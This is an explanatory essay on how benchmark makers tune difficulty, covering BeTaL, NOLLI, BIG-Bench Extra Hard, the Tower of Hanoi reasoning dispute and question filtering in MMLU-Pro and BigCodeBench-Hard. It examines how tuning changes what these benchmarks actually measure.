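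The numbers in this example are invented. Setting A has 15 particle moves on a board that stays still, so it mainly tests whether a model can keep careful track of positions. Setting B rotates the board twice and has no other actions, so it tests whether a model can work out how a rotation changes positions. A model passes an item only if it gets every action right.

| Model | Success per particle move | Success per board turn | Score on setting A | Score on setting B |
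|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 95.5% | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| Model X | 99% | 60% | 86% | 36% |
| Model Y | 92% | 85% | 29% | 72% |

Settings A and B both hit the target score exactly, but model X scores far higher than model Y on A and far lower on B. The choice of setting therefore determines which model ranks higher.

The BeTaL experiments suggest that tuning difficulty can change what a benchmark tests in practice. For the hard spatial target, the designers generally chose large boards and many types of action. For the easier targets, they cut board actions almost to zero and kept a moderate number of particle actions. A benchmark tuned to 25% would test reasoning about a moving board more than one tuned to 50%. The parameters also don't fully determine the content of each item. One sample item lists five actions and asks where the board is at the end. None of the actions shifts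 the board, so a model can give its starting point as the answer and ignore every turn and move.

In an experiment with the airline task, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent new parameters and added the feasible ones to the generator. These included how cooperative the customer is, whether the customer states preferences clearly, and whether information arrives all at once or bit by bit. With these parameters, scores came as close as 1.1 points to the 50% target and 1.7 points to the 25% target. A tester could therefore get the same 50% average from complicated bookings, which would mainly test planning, or from difficult customers, which would mainly test conversation.

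Lundy and colleagues found a similar split in DyVal, a benchmark whose generator builds each problem as a network of dependent steps. They searched once for the settings with the highest error rate and once for settings where errors were high relative to the size of the problem. GPT-5.4 nano failed 99.4% of items at the top ten settings from the first search and 91.1% at those from the second. The top 100 settings from the two searches had only six in common. Problems from the first search mostly had 7 to 10 layers of steps, while those from the second mostly had 2 or 3. Reporting only that a benchmark has an error rate above 90% would hide this difference.

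Changing a setting can also make a benchmark test an ability that its makers did not intend to measure. In one arithmetic search with a target score of 25%, o4-mini had solved every item in the earlier rounds. Grok 4 then chose eight squaring operations in a row, which turn a starting value of 40 into a number with about 411 digits. These items would be harder partly because the numbers are so long, as with large numbers in AIME questions.

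Errors in the items can lower scores too. The paper's sample airline task requests a flight search from New York to Detroit, but the stored solution searches from Phoenix to Dallas. This error may be harmless, since a search doesn't change the database. A similar error in a booking task would make a correct agent fail, and BeTaL would count the failure as difficulty. If some settings produced more errors than others, BeTaL would tend to select those settings when the requested score was low.

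Dsouza and colleagues mention realism and diversity as possible future objectives for BeTaL. QuickScope already has an option that favours settings unlike those it has found. Without this option, 81 DyVal settings met the standard for being reliably hard, all of them arithmetic problems. With it, only 46 did, but six of these involved linear equations.

### Whether transfer to other models settles the question

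Dsouza and colleagues also tested the finished benchmarks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the airline task, these models scored much like o4-mini. On the other two tasks, their scores were further from the targets but still broadly reflected the intended levels of difficulty. The researchers call this strong evidence that the benchmarks test "fundamental cognitive capabilities" rather than exploit a particular model's weaknesses.

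The results make it less likely that the search merely found quirks of o4-mini, but they don't show that the items test the intended ability. Longer numbers, vaguer instructions and wrong answer keys would lower the scores of all three models, and the scores would still transfer. The models may also share weaknesses, because developers train them in similar ways on similar data. A better test would be to build several benchmarks on which o4-mini scores 50%, each with different settings, and check whether they rank other models in the same order. Comparing the scores with an outside measure of spatial reasoning or customer service would help too.

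Benchmark makers who mainly want to separate models can also build that into the target. In *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026), a model tries to write a mathematics question that exactly one of two other models will answer correctly. It first tests questions on both models over four rounds. The best of the five question writers tested succeeded in only 44.9% of sessions, so writing a single question that separates two models is still difficult. Even a success is weak evidence that the question separates them, because if each model has an even chance of answering correctly, exactly one will do so half the time by luck.

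### How NOLLI's makers set three levels of difficulty

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used score bands instead of exact targets. It has 15 types of puzzle, 10 in both English and Korean and five only in Korean, which makes 25 tasks. Each task has Easy, Medium and Hard tiers of 100 items each, or 7,500 items in total. A program checks that every puzzle has exactly one solution.

The reference model was Gemini 3 Flash at its medium reasoning setting. For each task, the researchers adjusted the generator until this model scored 65–85% on the Easy tier, 40–60% on Medium and 15–35% on Hard, with at least 10 points between neighbouring tiers. The table gives some of the resulting settings.

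| Puzzle | Settings (Easy / Medium / Hard) | Gemini 3 Flash's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (English) | 41 / 38 / 33 digits given at the start | 81% / 52% / 23% |
| SAT Puzzle (English): work out who is guilty from a list of clues | 9 / 11 / 14 suspects | 79% / 53% / 17% |
| Time: work out a date from relative statements | 34% / 60% / 91% of items use the traditional 60-day cycle | 77% / 54% / 19% |
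| Kinship: name a relative from a conversation | 15 / 62 / 112 irrelevant remarks; 4–5 / 3–4 / 2–3 steps between relatives | 77% / 46% / 31% |

Of the 75 tiers, 72 ended up inside their bands, including 51 that the researchers had tuned until they fit. The 24 untuned tiers are a fairer test. They are the Korean versions of eight puzzle types, for which the researchers copied the English settings. Of these, 21 were in band and three were 2 to 7 points too easy. The researchers left those three unchanged so that the English and Korean versions would stay comparable.

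Because the settings are fixed, anyone can generate new puzzles if the published ones leak into training data. New puzzles keep the order of the tiers and their approximate difficulty, at least for the six of 15 puzzle types that Choi and colleagues tested. They generated 50 new items for each of 24 tiers. Gemini 3 Flash scored inside the band on 20 tiers and missed by up to 7 points on the other four. With 50 items per tier, two or three misses would be likely even if the model's true accuracy were exactly in the middle of every band. The tiers stayed in order for all eight tasks, with gaps of at least 10 points.

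### How far the tiers hold for other models

Choi and colleagues tested 15 models but excluded three from the tier analysis because they scored below 3% overall. For the remaining 12 models on 25 tasks, scores fell from Easy to Medium to Hard in 255 of 300 model-task pairs (85%), or 94% if ties count as correct. Three tiers would fall in the right order by chance about one time in six.

The score levels transferred much less well than the order. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 52.3% on the whole benchmark, while the 15 tested models ranged from 0.9% to 84.9%. GPT-5.5 scored highest and averaged about 96% on the English letter-for-digit sums, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 48.7%. Calibrating to one model did not prevent a ceiling effect for a stronger one. Using three tiers reduces this problem because the Hard tier can still separate models that get nearly everything right on the Easy tier.

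Choi and colleagues also retuned four tasks with Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as reference models. Both models' scores reached the target bands, and in seven of the eight versions, all three models scored highest on Easy and lowest on Hard. The scores depended heavily on the reference model. The table shows two cipher puzzles with settings tuned to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Korean version works with jamo, the letters that make up each Korean syllable block.

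| Puzzle (Easy / Medium / Hard) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English cipher | 82% / 55% / 21% | 73% / 11% / 6% | 47% / 15% / 14% |
| Korean cipher | 73% / 60% / 20% | 98% / 95% / 35% | 11% / 18% / 0% |

DeepSeek scored near 50% on the Medium tier of both the English and Korean ciphers. Gemini scored 44 points lower than DeepSeek on the English cipher and 35 points higher on the Korean one. A single scale of ability and difficulty can't describe this, because the two ciphers draw on different skills. Choosing another reference model would change both the level of the scores and which puzzles count as equally difficult.

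The same issue affects comparisons between languages. Choi and colleagues tuned the released benchmark's English and Korean ciphers separately, so Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.0% and 54.7% by design. We can't tell from these scores whether Korean ciphers are harder for Gemini. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.0% in English and 69.3% in Korean, but part of that difference may come from how well Gemini handles each language. Choi and colleagues therefore don't treat the cipher results as a controlled comparison. On the eight puzzle types with identical settings in both languages, the gaps for all 12 models were between −2.7 and +5.0 points.

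### What changed between the tiers

Harder NOLLI puzzles are often no larger than easier ones. In seven of the 15 types, the most obvious measure of size doesn't grow from Easy to Hard. For example, English cipher texts shrink from 20–24 letters to 6–10, while the number of encryption steps rises from one to two. Choi and colleagues take this as a reason to measure difficulty by model scores instead of puzzle size. The evidence supports this choice, but it also means that targeting a lower score band can change what a puzzle tests.

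Kinship is the clearest case. Easy items mainly require a model to follow a long chain of relatives. Hard items have shorter chains, but far more irrelevant conversation and more terms for close relatives that are easy to confuse. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 77% on the Easy tier to 31% on the Hard tier, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59% on the Easy tier, 54% on the middle tier and 77% on the Hard tier. With 100 items per tier, the rise from 59% to 77% is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Opus 4.8 was probably better at ignoring irrelevant conversation and telling similar terms apart than at following long chains.

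A model's score can fall within the requested band even when the test gives little information about its ability, as happened with Qwen3.5-27B on the Korean cipher. Qwen had solved none of the original items in any tier. To reach the three bands, Choi and colleagues replaced some of the ciphers with a much simpler task, undoing a reversed string, which Qwen solved 92–98% of the time. These items made up 80% of the Easy tier, 54% of Medium and 27% of Hard, and Qwen scored 75%, 53% and 25%. All three scores are within their bands, but they mostly reflect the share of reversed strings. If all items discriminate equally well, the Medium tier gives about a tenth as much information about Qwen's ability as a test on which it has a 50% chance of solving each item.

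## BIG-Bench Extra Hard and Tower of Hanoi: when harder tasks test something else

Benchmark makers can raise difficulty by rewriting their tasks or, if they have a task generator, by making the same task bigger. Google DeepMind rewrote the tasks of an older benchmark to create BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark from February 2025. A June 2025 study by Apple researchers used bigger versions of Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution roughly doubles in length with every added disk. Scores fell sharply in both cases, partly because the harder tasks required abilities that the easier ones hardly tested.

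### How BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced 23 tasks

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the makers of the older benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, started from a large collaborative collection called BIG-bench and chose 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. By early 2025, leading models had near-perfect scores on many of these tasks.

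BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one, either new or adapted, that is meant to test a similar skill. Each draft task was tested on two Gemini reference models, one general-purpose and one that reasons at length before it answers, and made harder as needed until both scored below 70%. The finished benchmark has 4,520 items, with 200 for every task except one, which has 120.

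The rule set an upper limit on the reference models' scores but no lower one, so a task met it whether they scored 69% or 2%. Some tasks were so hard at launch that even good models scored close to zero. NOLLI also required its reference model to score above a minimum in each tier.

The new tasks differ from the old ones in more than difficulty, as these five pairs show.

| Older task | Replacement | What the replacement adds |
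|---|---|---|
| Evaluate an expression built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" | Find the true expression among several that contain sums and statements about capital cities | Arithmetic and geography |
| Choose the sentence whose adjectives are in the usual English order | Work out an invented adjective order from examples and apply it | Learning a new rule |
| Say which of two statements is sarcastic | Classify three online replies and get all three right | Consistency over several judgements |
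| Close a sequence of open brackets | Find the first mistake in a worked solution to a bracket problem | Checking someone else's reasoning |
| Answer a question about a small table of penguins | Answer a question about a larger table with a known kind of damage | Repairing data before using it |

The adjective task shows how a rewrite can improve validity. A model could pass the old version by recognizing which sentence sounded normal, because its training data contained many sentences in the usual order. It can't do this with an invented order, but the new task measures how well a model learns a rule from examples. A model that is excellent at ordinary English word order may be poor at that, so a lower score doesn't show weaker knowledge of grammar.

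In the logic task, a model can now fail because it gets the capital of Gambia wrong. Suppose an item depends on four such facts and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. Even with perfect logic, it would get all four right only 81% of the time.

The sarcasm task became harder mostly because its marking rule requires a model to judge all three replies correctly. If a model judges each reply correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right 0.8³ = 51% of the time. The guessing rate falls from 50% to 12.5%. The average is now close to the most informative level for a single item, but marking the three judgements separately would give more information about the model, because the bundled mark treats one mistake and three mistakes alike. At 80% accuracy per reply, the bundled mark keeps about 79% of the information in the three separate marks.

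Averaged over the tasks, inputs in BIG-Bench Extra Hard are also about six times as long as in BIG-Bench Hard, and models' answers are about seven times as long. A model therefore needs to find relevant details in long texts and reason through many steps without errors, whichever of the 23 skills the task is supposed to test.

### The harmonic mean and the launch scores

The headline score of BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to a model's worst tasks than an ordinary average does. With each task's accuracy s in percentage points, the formula is

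score = 23 / [1/(s₁ + 1) + 1/(s₂ + 1) + … + 1/(s₂₃ + 1)]

The makers add one point to each accuracy because a single zero would otherwise make the result undefined.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 20 tasks and zero on the other three. Its ordinary average is 69.6%, but its harmonic mean is only about 7%. If it then gets 5% on each of the three weak tasks, which takes ten more right answers per task, the average rises by less than one point, while the harmonic mean rises to about 31%. The harmonic mean is useful for finding models without serious gaps, but it measures overall progress poorly when some scores are near zero, because a few lucky answers can change it a lot.

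At launch, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a harmonic mean of 9.8%. The best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, had a harmonic mean of 44.8% and an ordinary average of 54.2%. The choice of average changed how some models ranked. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, got more items right than Gemini 2.0 Flash but had a lower harmonic mean.

Reasoning models had their largest advantage on counting, planning, arithmetic and tasks that resemble computer algorithms, and a much smaller one on common sense, humour, sarcasm and causation. The same 70% limit had therefore produced two different kinds of difficulty. Longer reasoning overcame much of the first kind within a few months, but helped less with the second.

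Small models showed a floor effect. In *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on training models with generated puzzles, a model of about 7 billion parameters scored roughly 11%, less than it would have scored by always giving each task's most common answer. The paper's training method raised the score to 14.3%, a relative improvement of about 27% but a gain of only three percentage points.

Some of the remaining failures have little to do with the intended skills. When *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, the marking program could not find a final answer in 42.9% of the outputs and counted those as wrong. The model's accuracy was 7.9% overall and about 14% on the outputs with a readable answer. Its harmonic mean was 3.1%, within a point of the figure published with the benchmark, so the original low score probably includes many such failures too.

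### Scores in 2026

Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models score much higher. The table uses figures from the Gemma 4 model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

| Model | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.4% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 64.8% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.0% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33.1% | 58.6% | 69.4% |
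| Gemma 4 E2B | 21.9% | 43.4% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, without thinking | 19.3% | 42.4% | 67.6% |

The scores on the model card are probably ordinary averages, since its 19.3% for Gemma 3 27B is close to the ordinary average of 18.8% that the benchmark's makers reported and far from their harmonic mean of 4.9%. Gemma 4 31B's 74.4% should therefore be compared with o3-mini's ordinary average of 54.2%, not its better-known harmonic mean of 44.8%. Gemma 4 31B can run on a single powerful graphics card, and its average is already above the limit that the makers had set for each task. Larger models may well score higher, since Gemma 4 31B gets 19.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, less than the leading models of 2025.

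The benchmark still separates the Gemma models well. The two largest are 9.6 points apart, about ten standard errors by Miller's formula. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, they are 2 points apart, or about half a standard error.

The extra difficulty may measure reasoning, judging by the last two rows. Gemma 3 27B beats the far smaller Gemma 4 E2B by 7.6 points on MMLU-Pro, which has a large share of factual knowledge, but loses by 2.6 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Gemma 4 E2B reasons before it answers, while the card's results for Gemma 3 are without thinking. The models also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it fits the launch results, in which models that reason at length gained most.

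### Making a puzzle harder by adding disks

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to study how reasoning models' accuracy changes as puzzles get harder. They set no target score because they wanted to cover the full range of difficulty, from puzzles that models almost always solve to puzzles they never do. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap places. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross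 in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model that doesn't reason at length. They also tested o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program replayed each list of moves and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even if it was longer than necessary. An attempt failed if it included an illegal move.

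On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended thinking matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes. At larger sizes, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, which the paper calls a collapse. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, even though most were far from their length limits. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how the models reason.

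### How many errors a long solution allows

The same method solves Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks. A player can follow the shortest solution by alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. With more disks, the player must repeat these steps more times without a mistake.

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from an error. Its chance of finishing a puzzle with L moves is p^L, so a score of 50% requires p = 0.5^(1/L). Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so p must be about 99.93%, or one error in roughly 1,500 moves. The table also shows the scores of two models with fixed accuracies.

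| Disks | Moves | Accuracy per move needed for 50% | Score at 99.9% per move | Score at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97.8% | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 99.46% | 88.1% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 99.73% | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% | 35.9% | 90.3% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 99.98% | 1.7% | 66.4% |

With five disks, the test mainly shows whether a model knows how to solve the puzzle. With ten, both models in the table know how, but their scores differ by 54 points because one slips ten times as often. This difference matters because an AI agent on a long job also needs to avoid slips. But avoiding slips is a different skill from planning, so a benchmark labelled "planning" would be misleading at ten disks.

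Adding disks is also a crude way to reach a target score. Each disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the score. A model that scores 80% would drop to 64% with one more disk, then to 41%, 17% and 3%. The other puzzles allow finer steps. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar model of accumulating errors to link success to solution length. It gives the shortest Checker Jumping solution as (N + 1)² − 1 moves for N checkers of each colour, so going from nine to ten lengthens the solution from 99 moves to 120. If the chance of an error per move stayed the same, a model that scored 50% with nine would score about 43% with ten.

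A model's score can collapse suddenly even if its error rate per move stays constant. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to 99.33% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would solve 43% of seven-disk puzzles but only 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and the paper reports that it collapsed at nine disks.

Other results suggest that the error rate per move rises with the number of disks rather than staying constant. With ten disks, the first mistake typically came within about 100 moves. If that reflected a steady accuracy of about 99% per move, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would solve only 73% of five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. It also made mistakes before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with ten. Perhaps the models track larger stacks less reliably, or work through each move less carefully when the answer is very long.

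Solution length explains even less about differences in difficulty between puzzles. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take around 100 moves, but mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If so, the two puzzles differ partly in how familiar they are to the models, which a shared scale of "complexity" doesn't show.

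### The dispute over output limits

The study drew press coverage and quick rebuttals. In one, Lawsen and colleagues argued that the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could write, so failing them showed nothing about reasoning.

The limit was 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At roughly ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. The prompt also required the complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer, which would double these figures. The objection is sound for 13 disks or more and plausible for 12. But eight disks would need only about 5,000 tokens even with the list written twice, so the limit can't explain why models already failed at eight.

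In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed all results for more than 12 disks and defended the rest. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first error usually came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, long before the model could run out of space.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached, and ran the test ten times for each number of disks from three to ten. The success rate still dropped as the number of disks rose, and the model struggled from about eight disks. They also had two copies of the model take turns and discuss the puzzle. This worked worse. The pair struggled from four disks onwards, and in most runs they made legal moves back and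 forth without finishing.

The experiment rules out the output limit as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the model didn't understand the puzzle. All 255 moves still had to be right, so small errors could add up as before. Each short request also gives the model the new task of working out from the disks' positions which part of the plan comes next.

Another objection was that models normally choose each token partly at random, so one unlucky choice in a long answer could ruin an otherwise correct solution. When Shojaee and colleagues turned off this randomness for DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, one fewer than before, so random choices were not the main cause. But a model without randomness can still make systematic mistakes, which also accumulate.

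The researchers also put a solution method in the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They read this as a weakness in carrying out logical steps. One would also expect this result if the models already knew the method for Tower of Hanoi and failed through slips. The evidence for Checker Jumping is weaker because the pseudocode in the prompt described a trial-and-error search, so a model that followed it would still have had to find the solution.

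### River crossings that nobody could solve

The critics were clearly right about River Crossing. The Apple researchers kept the boat at three seats as they added pairs. As Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain, a puzzle with a boat for k people has a solution only if k is at least 4 or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1. With a three-seat boat, puzzles with six or more pairs therefore have no solution, but the original study counted every attempt at them as a failure.

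The revised paper leaves out these cases. It says that puzzles with six or more pairs need a boat that holds four, which changes the nature of the problem. It also says that the main finding stands because models mostly failed with three or more pairs. That defence holds for the models in the study but not for reasoning models in general, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable puzzles that used a two-person boat, including the one with three pairs.

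Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles and found that size was a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle can be solved by repeating a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no move breaks the rules, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. With five pairs and three seats, pairs have to split up, and few sequences of moves are legal. A benchmark maker who added pairs to lower the score, while also enlarging the boat to keep the puzzle solvable, could end up with an easier test.

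These results support a narrower claim than Apple's, which is that several reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves, even with enough room to do so. The experiments don't show how much of this came from poor planning and how much from slips.

By November 2025, an AI system had solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave a small OpenAI model the solution strategy and asked it for one move at a time. For each move, the system collected answers until one led by a set number of votes.

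Voting works well because it reduces the error rate at every step. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time and all wrong answers agree, the worst case. With a required lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, and the system would finish the 20-disk puzzle about 34% of the time. With a lead of four, it would finish 99% of the time. The underlying model understands the puzzle equally well in both cases. Since the system received the strategy, its success shows that a suitable procedure can remove slips, not that the model could have planned the solution alone.

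### Rating what each item demands

Before publishing, a benchmark maker can check whether tuning has changed what the benchmark tests by rating the abilities its items require before and after tuning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 guides for such ratings, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover broad abilities such as attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and judging what one knows. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the item is and its volume, which is roughly how long a competent person would need to complete it.

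GPT-4o used the guides to rate about 16,000 items from 20 benchmarks. For each of 15 language models, the researchers plotted the success rate against the level of each demand and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. A separate program learned to predict from the ratings whether a model would pass an item. It was right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, including on items it had not seen, which suggests the ratings capture much of what makes items hard.

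Many of the benchmarks did not match their labels. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required specialized knowledge and the ability to judge one's own uncertainty. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, consisted almost entirely of medium-difficulty items, so it measured much weaker or stronger models poorly.

A benchmark maker could apply the method to a tuned benchmark by rating samples of the old and new items, then comparing the average level on each scale. For the logic task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the ratings should rise for arithmetic and knowledge as well as logical reasoning. Going from five to ten disks in Tower of Hanoi should mostly raise the rating for volume. If the rating for the intended ability barely changes while others rise, the maker has lowered the score by changing what the benchmark measures. The same comparison could help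 makers choose among the many BeTaL settings that give one reference model the same score.

The ratings depend on how well the rating model understands the item, so they would probably have missed the impossible river crossings. A puzzle with six pairs and a three-seat boat reads just like one with five pairs, and a rater would probably call it slightly harder. A short program can check whether a puzzle is solvable. With 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, there are at most 2^13 = 8,192 positions, and the program can search them all in well under a second.

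## MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard: keeping the questions that a panel of models fails

Benchmark designers can also lower the average score without writing harder questions, by giving existing questions to a panel of models and keeping the ones that few of the models answer correctly. MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam from 2024, and BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, both used this method. It takes little effort and reliably lowers scores, but the result depends on which models are on the panel. A panel member can lose several points because its own failures helped to choose the questions, and weaker models may score so close to the guessing rate that their ranking is mostly noise.

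### SWAG and HellaSwag

The method grew out of adversarial filtering, which Zellers, Bisk and colleagues introduced in *SWAG* (2018). Each SWAG question gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings, and the test taker picks the most likely one. Models had done well on similar tests by noticing differences in style between right and wrong answers, such as length. To prevent this, the researchers had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. They trained simple classifiers to spot the generated endings by their style, replaced the endings that were easy to spot, and repeated this until the classifiers' accuracy had fallen from about 60% to near chance. People answered 88% of the final questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

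BERT, a newer language model from Google, soon scored over 86%. In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues found that BERT still scored 74.8% when they hid the start of the caption, so the wrong endings must have had a recognizable style. They built a new set with a better text generator and used BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the filter. People scored 95.6% on it. The best model was BERT-Large, at 47.3%, even though the researchers had chosen the wrong endings to fool it. They concluded that benchmarks would have to keep changing as models improved.

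### What a filter removes

Unlike SWAG's filter, which replaced wrong answers but kept the questions, later filters discard questions, and this can change what a benchmark covers. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warned that such filtering can remove tests of skills that the task requires but the filter model has mastered. For example, if the filter model handles negation well, few questions about negation will remain, and a new model that handles it badly will lose few points.

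They also objected that a filter favors models that differ from the filter model, whether or not they are better. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and there are five questions that both get wrong. If the makers keep only the 20 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 75%, although they scored the same on the full set. A developer could exploit this by training a model on different data from A's, so that its mistakes fall on questions the filter removed.

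Keeping the questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have this fault, and that a model knows the true answer to 90% of the faulty questions and 90% of the sound ones. It fails 95 of the 950 sound questions and at least 45 of the 50 faulty ones, because its correct answers don't match the key. Faulty questions make up 5% of the pool but about a third of the questions the model fails.

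Bowman and Dahl agreed that many benchmarks had become too easy to show further progress. They argued for test sets that are harder or much larger, with carefully checked answers, but thought that selecting questions that a model fails was neither necessary nor sufficient for building such test sets.

### Eighteen filters compared

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of filter model matters, using 18 models and four existing data sets. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

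Phang and colleagues adapted a filtering method called AFLite, which represents each question as a list of numbers that a model computes when processing it. AFLite trains many weak classifiers, each on a different random part of the data, to predict the answers from these numbers. If enough classifiers predict an answer correctly, AFLite removes the question as too easy. It repeats this process until a round removes few questions. The researchers filtered each data set with each of the 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

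Stronger filter models generally produced questions that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. On both MNLI and SNLI, scores clustered between 35% and 45%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. In that narrow range, a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking, which changed greatly from one filter to another. On the two common-sense tests, most models stayed far above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

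Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter shared its base model, and none rose. A base model is the version that exists before training on a specific task. The researchers trained the filter and the tested model separately, so the weaknesses the two models shared came from their common base. ANLI, a data set of questions people wrote to fool a particular model, showed a similar pattern. In two of its three rounds, the targeted model scored well below chance, while most others scored near chance.

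Stronger filters also left more questions on which people disagreed, as measured by the average agreement among the five people who labelled each MNLI and SNLI question. These questions could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment doesn't show which. Phang and colleagues suggested combining several filter models to be less unfair to any one of them, but noted that this would not solve the problem of disputed answers.

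### The two panel rules

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. By mid-2024, most of the leading models scored 86–87% on MMLU. To build MMLU-Pro, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave the MMLU questions to eight models and dropped those that more than four answered correctly. This removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions, or 42%.

All eight were small models with downloadable weights. Four were from Meta's Llama 2 series, in two sizes with a base and a chat version of each. Two were versions of Yi-6B, and the others were Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The panel therefore covered only four model families and included none of the leading models.

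BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python programming tasks that require functions from a wide range of software libraries. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) lists three criteria for the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard. A task must use more than two libraries, have a longer reference solution than average, and be solved by fewer than half of the evaluated models. The first two criteria favour long tasks that combine many parts, so a low score partly reflects how much code a model can write without a mistake.

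Neither rule sets a target score, but each limits the panel's average. If at most four of eight models pass each question, the panel can't average more than 50% on the questions that remain. For BigCodeBench-Hard, the average must be below 50%. There is no lower limit, so a task that nobody can solve always passes the filter. Among other benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam required every tested model to fail each question, while TW-Formosa-Bench filtered questions to reach a score band.

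A benchmark's average score can fall below 50% because many of its tasks are far too hard. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), each of six models failed between 68% and 77% of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks. All six solved the same 14 tasks and failed the same 76. Only the other 58 tasks, 39% of the set, showed any difference between the models.

### What else changed in MMLU-Pro

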